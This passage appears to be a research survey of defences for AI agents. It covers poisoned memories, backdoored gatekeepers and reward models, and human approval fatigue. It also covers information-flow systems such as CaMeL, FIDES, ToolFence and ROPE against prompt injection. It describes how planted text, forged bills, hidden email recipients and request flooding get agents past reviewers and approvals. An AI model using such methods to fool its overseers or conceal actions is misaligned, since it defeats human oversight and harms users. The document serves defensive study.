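*SAFE-Mem* (2026) also labels what each claim would do if the agent accepted it. From lowest to highest, it ranks claims as descriptions, attributes, preferences, rules and permissions. A document might therefore be a good enough source for a supplier's address but not for permission to pay. If the user says "keep the settings in this document", only the claims the user referred to gain authority, and only as settings.

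### A correct origin with a wrong permission

Checking a note's provenance does not help when the right person granted a permission that no longer holds. Suppose the user approved payments to the supplier in March and cancelled the approval in April, but the memory writer missed the cancellation. The note's origin is correct, but the payment is unauthorized. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

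Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorized ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who lacked that power. The remaining false permissions cited the right people but had the wrong scope or had expired. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that attack success rates alone do not reveal this kind of over-blocking.

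An instruction to record only permissions from an authorized approver worked well in procurement and finance. In cybersecurity, it raised the rate of unauthorized actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writer produced more invalid updates and lost more genuine changes. Rebuilding the memory from the original history reduced errors in all three fields, but the effect depended on timing. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

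Payment approvals are better kept in a database that only an approver can change than in the agent's general memory. The payment tool can look up the payee, the limit and the expiry date there. The agent can still keep a note that an approval may exist, but the note doesn't count as the approval. Loosely worded permissions, such as "book whatever seems reasonable", are harder to store this way.

### Gatekeepers that learn from past decisions

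In all these cases, a false record changes what the agent or gatekeeper reads. If the gatekeeper learns its rules from examples, false data can also change how it decides. For example, a company might train a model to predict decisions on new access requests, using years of past requests that list the attributes of the requester and the resource and whether the request was allowed.

The agent's decision is a function *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the information about a request and *θ* is what the model learned from its training data. An attack at decision time changes part of *x*, such as an employee's department, but not *θ*. A training attack changes *θ* through bad examples, and can cause a wrong decision even when every fact in *x* is true. Correcting the false attribute fixes the first problem, but fixing the second requires someone to find the bad examples and retrain the model.

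Early work on learned access control considered attacks at decision time. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey by Nobi, Krishnan, Sandhu and others, warned that an attacker could gain access by supplying manipulated information about users and resources, or by hiding attributes. Such attacks are harder to rule out with a learned model than with the written policies that PTaCL can analyse, because it is difficult to see why the model decides as it does. The survey lists this opacity and a shortage of public data from real organisations among the field's main limitations.

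Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to personal agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various situations, then built a system to predict their answers. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 66.9% of the time when it had no history from the user. Having one to four earlier queries improved accuracy by 10.8%.

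The system shows a language model some of the user's past decisions and also draws on those of people with similar preferences. A false entry in the user's own history would work much like a false memory, since deleting it would remove it from later prompts. Relying on similar users would give other people some influence over new decisions, and might give an attacker a reason to create fake users.

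The history can also be a poor guide even if no one has tampered with it. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for input. A developer who approves everything out of habit could teach such a system to stop asking.

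A counterparty could exploit the same habit. A supplier might send dozens of small, genuine invoices that busy clerks approve without much thought. A gatekeeper trained on those decisions could learn to treat this supplier's invoices as safe and approve a large false one. Every training record would be accurate, in that a clerk did approve each invoice.

### Hidden triggers in training data

An attacker with access to the training data can try to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) explains that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. It also reports that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so a larger dataset offers less protection than one might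 expect. An attacker could introduce these examples through outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

A reward model scores another model's answers during training, much as a reviewer judges an agent's actions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks in which a few poisoned examples teach a reward model to give manipulated scores when a trigger phrase appears. A reviewer with a similar backdoor might block dangerous payments in every test but approve one that contained the phrase. Reward models and reviewers have different jobs and training data, so these attacks do not show how easy it would be to poison a reviewer in use.

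Recording who supplied each training example would help a company trace and remove bad examples, but it would not identify a careless approval by an honest clerk. For large payments, a company can also keep a fixed rule outside the learned model, such as requiring that the finance office has registered the supplier's account. Poisoned training data cannot change that rule, although someone could still tamper with the register.

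## What people see when they are asked to approve

Many of the gatekeepers described so far refer uncertain cases to a person. That person also decides from signals, namely the text of the prompt and whatever they can see or remember of the session. The host program determines which parts of the tool call are displayed, and the agent often writes the explanation beside them. For some tools, a label from the supplier controls whether the prompt appears. A person may approve a harmful action even when the prompt displays it accurately, or may approve a harmless action only for the software to run a different one.

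### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode, in which a reviewer model decides on the agent's actions, is as safe as a typical user who clicks through prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

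The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the share of commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed.

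Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' drop, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, some of the drop could come from testers who click quickly and therefore see more prompts.

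Anthropic ran this comparison for its own product, and the set-up probably made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The commands were also openly dangerous, so an experienced tester who read one should usually have recognised the danger. The 13.6% therefore probably reflects attention more than skill. We can infer little from the result about how people or auto mode would handle a command that looks routine, or about how many harmless commands each would block.

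Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Approval rates and broad allow rules

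In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, whereas few care how an agent lists files.

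Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have the broad interpreter rules that auto mode suspends, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

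*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files, so the user had little basis for a decision.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 47.7% of the practitioners asked about permission requests said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

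Developers who review code carefully do not seem to take more care over approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, the figure was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so knowing about the danger does not appear to be enough to make people review actions closely.

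### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

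| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's configuration | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading passwords and keys | 35.0% |

The players were volunteers, many of whom probably came from a programmers' forum that had discussed the game, and one person could play many times. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and the players knew they were being tested. All of this should have made them more suspicious than usual, although the time limit had the opposite effect. The miss rates are therefore useful for comparing one kind of threat with another, but not for estimating how often people miss threats in everyday use.

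Players caught about 88% of obviously destructive commands, while testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. The commands and the people differed, but a gap this large suggests that people can recognise such commands when they expect them and stop looking for them when nearly every prompt is harmless.

The command that players missed most often ran a project script called "analyze", and 64.7% approved it. The script had a harmless name but sent data to an outside address. The agent's log, just above the prompt, displayed the script's contents. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run unknown code. They also blocked many ordinary requests, including 45% of those to clear out old build files.

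### When the agent chooses what the person sees

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, tested how people supervise an agent that uses websites. The sites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants did some tasks themselves and watched a recording of an agent doing others. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

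Supervisors avoided ten of the designs more often than people working alone did, and two less often. Four designs fooled nobody in either condition. The avoidance rate for pre-ticked boxes was 33% among people working alone and 80% among supervisors. But supervisors were slightly less likely to notice that a site was manipulating them. They did better mainly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen, and one said "I did not even see other ones." The agent's choices determined which facts they considered, even though it had not lied to them.

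*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that an attacker had turned against their users. Only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

People also approve actions they never requested when the prompt describes them accurately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven. Nearly all of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

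Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but gave weaker protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more than the first group.

### Showing the consequence

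Some harmful actions look harmless even to someone who reads every word of the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

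The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about requests of this and simpler kinds. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
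| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the events as proof. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two versions each let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

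Half of the requests in this study were malicious, so the volunteers had more reason to read them than someone who sees one bad request in a thousand. Better prompts also take about twice as long to judge, which matters less if there are fewer of them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that 39 of 48 participants preferred a few well-placed checks during a task to a single check at the end. These checks also cut the average time by 13.5%, though the study covered an agent's mistakes, not attacks.

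### Binding the approval to the action

A careful approval offers no protection if the action that runs differs from the one shown on the screen. Suppose a supervisor at the refund desk checks an order and approves a refund of $48. The system records only that she approved a refund on this ticket. If someone changes the pending amount to $480 before the payment goes out, the larger refund will carry her genuine approval.

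*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) distinguishes this from a case where the request is harmful from the start but the approval prompt leaves out the harmful part. In September 2026, Kumar tested released agent products and found some that had one of these two flaws, and one that correctly rejected a changed action.

Payment law already has a rule for this problem. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, explain that under European rules for remote payments, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code is valid only for those two values. Their own design extends the rule to every argument of an agent's call:

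1. A gateway on a separate machine, which the agent cannot reach, intercepts the call. It writes the tool's name and all the arguments in a standard form, Δ.
2. The gateway builds the prompt from Δ. The agent's explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, their phone signs a message that commits to *H*(Δ), a short fingerprint that changes if any part of Δ changes. The approval expires after a set time and works only once.
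4. The gateway runs the stored call and nothing else.

A system that receives the call again after approval can compare fingerprints instead. If Δ′ is the action about to run, the system refuses unless

*H*(Δ′) = *H*(Δ).

Kumar stresses that this comparison has to come after the last step at which anyone could alter the action.

The second step guards against a misleading description. In one test, a user asked an agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address without mentioning it. Kodathala and colleagues gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's version, which listed both recipients. Across all attacks in the experiment, the gateway's prompt raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that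 resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the gain for human approvers could be much smaller.

Binding also does not prevent fatigue. When an agent flooded a simulated person with requests, 45% to 60% of the attacks succeeded, even though the design limits how many requests an agent can make.

The arguments for an email or a payment describe nearly everything that will happen, but those for a shell command may not, as with the "analyze" script or the git command whose hook added an unapproved edit. To cover such a command fully, an approval would also need fingerprints of the script and every file it loads. No one could review all of that in a project with hundreds of outside packages, so running the command in a sandbox is more practical.

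## Gatekeepers that track where each value came from

An approval prompt can list every argument of a payment without showing where the agent got the account number. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling each value with its source when it enters the system. The label stays attached when the agent copies the value or combines it with others. Before a tool runs, the gatekeeper checks both its arguments and their labels. The memory systems described earlier do this for notes that last for months, while the systems below do it within a single task.

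### How labels combine

A label can record who may have influenced a value (its integrity) and who may see it (its confidentiality). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version in which labels are sets of people. If an agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

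If an agent summarizes the user's notes and a stranger's email together, the gatekeeper therefore lists the stranger as a possible writer of the summary. If Ana and Ben may read the notes, and Ben and Carla may read the email, only Ben may read the summary. Many systems simply label each value as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret.

Tracking where each value came from is hard with language models because anything a model has read can affect anything it writes. As with the data labels proposed for MCP, one untrusted email marks everything the model writes afterward as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues tried this with an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, with no attacker present. A more useful system has to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

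### One payment under CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text directly, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). Willison proposed this division, called the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay Rosa the $200 I owe her. Her account number is in her last email."

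1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: find Rosa's last email, extract the account number, and send $200 to it.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number, which gets the same label as the email.
4. The program calls the payment tool. The amount came from the user's request and the recipient came from the email.
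5. The interpreter checks the tool's policy before making the payment. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the call.

If the email also contains a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards mail. A planted account number is more dangerous because the program would run exactly as written, and only the label would show that the number came from outside. But Rosa's real account number has the same label, so the policy blocks the genuine payment too.

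Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo's banking suite by whether the program for the user's task could carry out the attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the program would never include. In the other 47, the program could carry out the attack as written. This division does not always hold. For a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could still determine which actions the agent took.

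The researchers also ran CaMeL on this suite with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, no attack succeeded in 588 completed runs, but CaMeL finished only 18 of 48 legitimate task runs with each model. With the policies off, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL finished 32 and 34 of the 48. The label checks stopped a few attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. This comparison probably undervalues the checks, since the attacks came from the benchmark and nobody had rewritten them to fool the quarantined model.

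Labels also protect only as far as the software tracks them. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer piece of text. They also found that CaMeL can leak secret data because it updates a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a value. If a program skips an assignment because the user's bank balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance.

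LLMbda, a programming language for agents, is designed to rule out such errors. Its designers proved that every program written in it has a property called noninterference, which means that untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted results, and secret inputs cannot affect public ones, unless the program explicitly makes an exception. The guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that runs the agent.

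### Hidden values in FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it and gives the planning model only a variable name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or use a quarantined model to extract something from it. For Rosa's payment, the planning model would call the payment tool with a variable that holds her account number, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call, as in CaMeL. The policy can differ by argument, so an email to a colleague the user named might need a trusted recipient but not a trusted message.

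FIDES can also limit the form of an extracted answer. If the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can be restricted to answering yes or no. A policy may let the planner act on that answer because a single bit cannot carry an instruction. This limits how far planted text can steer the agent, but it helps less in an approval check. At the refund desk, a yes or no to "Did a supervisor agree?" decides whether the shop pays. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

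With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had misclassified. But the labels in this test were unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company labelling its own data would not have a list of the fields that attackers will target.

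### Who may decide to trust a value

Information-flow control would be of little use without exceptions, so it has two operations for making them. Declassification releases secret data to someone its label excludes, and endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted. Both override a label, so the system also has to control who can cause the override.

Robust declassification requires that an attacker cannot influence the decision to release data. The same condition can apply to endorsement. Let *u* be everything that people with authority supply and *a* everything that anyone else can supply. Let *E*(*u*, *a*) be 1 if the system makes the exception and 0 if it doesn't. In a simplified form, the decision is robust if

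*E*(*u*, *a*) = *E*(*u*, *a′*) for every *u*, *a* and *a′*.

In other words, nothing an unauthorized person supplies can change whether the exception happens.

In the refund example, the agent set the ticket to "approved" on the customer's word. That endorsement depended on *a*, because a different message would have left the status unchanged. If only supervisors can set the status, the customer's message no longer determines it. The supervisor may still be wrong, and the $500 limit may still be a bad rule, but robustness addresses a different problem, in which a person without authority changes the signal that stands for someone else's consent.

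The condition treats a supervisor's click as part of *u*, even if the customer's story persuaded the supervisor to click. It therefore guarantees that an authorized person made the decision, but not that nobody misled that person.

FIDES has two rules: important actions must come from a trusted context, and only permitted readers may receive data. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing the first rule alone gives a form of robust declassification. Data can then go to other readers only through a call that no untrusted text influenced, so the system can assume that the user intended it.

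Garby and colleagues apply the idea to endorsement in Randori, an agent written in LLMbda. Its planning model can mark certain values for endorsement only while writing the program, before it sees any real tool output. It first does trial runs on simulated data, so it can correct mistakes without reading anything an attacker wrote. With the Qwen3.7-plus model, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking task runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

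### Source rules for each argument

An endorsement in Randori is part of a program. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, instead give each sensitive argument of a tool call its own rule about sources. A language model reads the user's request and the tool definitions and chooses among three kinds of rule:

- The value must match one in the request or in a trusted record.
- The value must appear in the output of a particular earlier call.
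- The agent may choose the value freely, because the argument is not sensitive.

If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill file, the amount has to match the request, and the recipient has to appear in the output of the call that read the file. The permission can be used only once. If a web page suggests another account and the agent tries to pay it, ordinary software rejects the call, even though the tool and the amount are correct. If the agent needs a tool that the original rules left out, a separate model can approve adding it.

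The rules for individual arguments provide much of the protection. Removing these rules raised attack success against a Llama 3.3 agent from 5.1% to 24.0% on a benchmark that combines planted text with poisoned memories. Removing the option to add permissions left attack success almost unchanged but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

*Agent-Sentry* learns its limits from earlier runs instead of deriving them from the request. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, check each action in up to three layers:

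1. A classifier looks at the sequence of tool calls and the sources of their arguments. It allows the action, blocks it or calls it ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, a list of known values from earlier legitimate runs allows familiar recipients and accounts, provided that they now come from a trusted source.
3. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request and short excerpts of the data.

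One test case shows why it helps to track a value's source as well as check it against an approved list. Some users ask the agent to email a colleague called Lily, while some attacks try to make it email her without the user's consent. A list that includes her address permits both. Agent-Sentry detects that in the attack her address came from a tool result, and its judge finds no user request to email anyone.

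Like Cline's approval flag, however, Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model, which reports where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry checks whether each value appears in its claimed source, but this catches only some false reports.

The main results come from different tests, so they show each system's trade-off better than they rank the systems:

| System and model | Benchmark | Attacks | Legitimate tasks |
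|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 (2026) | AgentDojo, banking | 0 of 231 succeeded | 37.5% completed; 66.7% with policies off |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 (2026) | AgentDojo, banking | 2 of 432 succeeded | 75% completed |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o (2025) | AgentDojo, four suites | None succeeded | 41–59% completed, depending on the suite; 70–99% for an ordinary agent |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max (2026) | AgentDojo, four suites | 0% succeeded | 64.3% completed; 66.3% without a defence |
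| Agent-Sentry with a rule-based classifier, Qwen 3.5 as judge (2026) | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 6.8% missed | 87.1% of legitimate runs allowed |

AgentDyn is a 2026 benchmark whose tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. Unlike the other figures, Agent-Sentry's 6.8% is a share of attacks that had already succeeded against an undefended agent, and its 87.1% is the share of recorded runs it would have allowed. Sequeira and colleagues also report better results, with 5.7% of attacks missed and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed, but for these they fitted and tested the system on the same runs.

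### "Pay the bill in this file"

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and someone has replaced the file with a forged bill. The user chose the file as the source of the account number. The decision to trust the file is robust, because the forger had no influence over that decision, but the forger still controls the account number the agent will trust.

The genuine account number and the forged one would both have the label "from this file", so a rule that checks only the label cannot tell them apart. The text-only bound from the compaction tests explains why reading the file may not help either, since a careful forgery can look just like a real bill.

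Each system therefore risks either refusing a genuine bill or paying a forged one. CaMeL's policies refuse both bills. Randori can endorse the file's contents and pay either bill, and both successful attacks against it were of this kind. ToolFence would block an account number that came from another source but accept the forged one in the file. Agent-Sentry's judge looks for passages that don't belong in a bill, such as an instruction to use a different account, but Sequeira and colleagues concede that a convincing fake invoice could get past it.

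Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general. The same file-payment case was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers placed it outside the threats they meant to stop.

The cautious choice can block legitimate actions even when nobody is attacking. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to collect an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The agent finds the genuine bill, but the account number appears only there. Their defence, also called ROPE, refuses the payment because anyone could have written the text of the bill.

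### What source authentication adds

The two bills would have different labels if the system could verify who issued them. ROPE accepts a sensitive value only from the user's request, the user's own protected records, or an authenticated source that the user named. If the user says to follow Alice's email, and the mail system has verified the sender, ROPE can accept an account number from that email. It rejects a number from a stranger who merely uses the name "Alice". A valid signature is not enough unless the user also named the source, because an advertiser can sign an advertisement too.

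The electricity company could sign its bill with a key that the payment system can identify as the company's. If the user had named the company, the gatekeeper could accept the account number in the signed bill and refuse one from an altered copy. Ma and colleagues note that platforms already hold much of the information these checks need, but coverage is uneven and the information has to reach the gatekeeper.

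Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signatures to an agent's instructions and working record. Each authenticated prompt includes a signed copy of the user's original request and of the prompt it came from. When one prompt leads to another, the new permissions are

new policy = parent policy ∩ tool policy ∩ organisation policy.

Later prompts can lose permissions but never gain them. Authenticated context protects the record of what has happened so far. After each step, the system computes a new fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, the signature on the request and the result:

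*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ signature ‖ result).

If someone later inserts a false approval into the history, the fingerprints no longer match. This would stop an attacker from changing the bill in the agent's record after the agent had read it. But if the file was already forged when the agent opened it, the chain records the forged version. Rajagopalan and Rao say that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and that it depends on good policies. They report detecting every attack in six categories, but give few details of the evaluation. Rajagopalan also works for a company that sells this kind of security.

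Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates for purchases. When the user is present, the merchant and the user sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs an intent mandate in advance that sets conditions such as a price limit. For purchases, the cart mandate resolves much of the problem with the bill file, because the payee and the amount no longer depend on unsigned text that the agent found.

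An intent mandate leaves more of the choice to the agent. It can prove that the user allowed a purchase of running shoes for up to $120, but the agent chooses among offers that merchants describe in their own words. A merchant can exaggerate in its description, and all the signatures will still be valid.

A signed bill, like a signed identity token, can still contain false data. The signature doesn't show that the electricity company read the meter correctly, that the user owes the money, or that nobody stole the signing key. These gaps matter most when the signer is a counterparty, who can sign a false invoice with a valid key.

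A gatekeeper can also approve a wrong value because the user supplied it. In one set of tests, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". Signing the request would only have confirmed that the user had sent it.

### Lost tasks, labelling work and reliance on models

The most serious practical objection to these systems is that they block too much legitimate work. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of four models. CaMeL was also slow in a test with Qwen3-max, taking about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

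Some of the lost work is intentional. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed tell the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions, which FIDES's policy forbids. Rules that depend on the request recover some of the rest. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Another remedy is to ask the user about blocked actions, but people often approve such prompts without reviewing them closely.

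Someone also has to decide which tools can do harm and which fields outsiders can write to. One tool may return both trustworthy and untrustworthy fields, as the accounting system does in the memory example. ROPE's designers had Claude Opus 4.8 draft a table of sensitive arguments and then reviewed it. They argue that this is a one-time job for each set of tools, and that leaving out an argument removes the guarantee only for that argument. This is more reassuring for a bank with eleven tools than for a user who keeps installing new ones, because the table has to cover each new tool.

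Agent-Sentry avoids much of this work by learning from past runs, but those runs need to resemble future use. When Sequeira and colleagues trained it on their own collection and tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the rule-based version allowed 79.1% of legitimate runs.

Critics can also object that a language model still makes the difficult decisions. In ROPE, a model chooses the source rules for each task. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced Opus in this role, it loosened 67 default rules, up from 2, and attack success rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. ROPE can ignore every change that loosens a default. With that restriction, no attacks succeeded, but at most 18.3% of tasks were completed with the cheaper models.

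These models at least choose the rules without reading untrusted text, so an outsider cannot steer their choices. Agent-Sentry's judge lacks this protection because it reads excerpts that an attacker may have written. Used alone, it blocked 95.4% of attacks with a carefully tuned prompt but only 75.5% with a basic one. In the full system, which includes a trained classifier, 3.1% of actions reached the judge. This limits how often it can make a mistake, but those actions are also the hardest to judge.

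### Tests by attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows little about an attacker who studies the defence and tries again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when attackers adapted to defences inside the model's own input, their success rate rose from almost zero to more than 90%. The paper extended Progent's own adaptive tests to examine a defence outside the model, and found that attack success did not rise (4.2% before adaptation and 2.6% after). The study used one open-weight model and three repetitions, and left testing CaMeL for future work.

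Ma and colleagues used a program that rewrites each attack over six rounds while testing it against the running defence. Attack success barely changed for ROPE. For DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement, it rose from 7.1% to 28.5% with the Qwen3-235B model. Progent did worse than in the other study, with more than 12% of attacks succeeding on two models, so its resistance seems to depend on the model and the attack. CaMeL was again left out because it completed no AgentDyn tasks even without an attacker.

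ROPE achieves its result because it never reads untrusted text to decide where that text came from, so rewording an attack cannot change the label. ToolFence checks sources in a similar way, but its tests used fixed templates and attacks written against other systems. Even so, attacks spread over many steps succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max. Agent-Sentry's designers tried three styles of planted text and found similar results for each, which is weaker evidence than a test using attacks that respond to the defence.

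An attacker can also exploit something the policy does not check, without changing the labels. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their fixed tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, so there was no tool call to block. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had asked it to message. In the remaining 7, the user had let a sensitive value come entirely from text that an attacker could write. Users who know the value can prevent this last kind of attack by stating it in the request.
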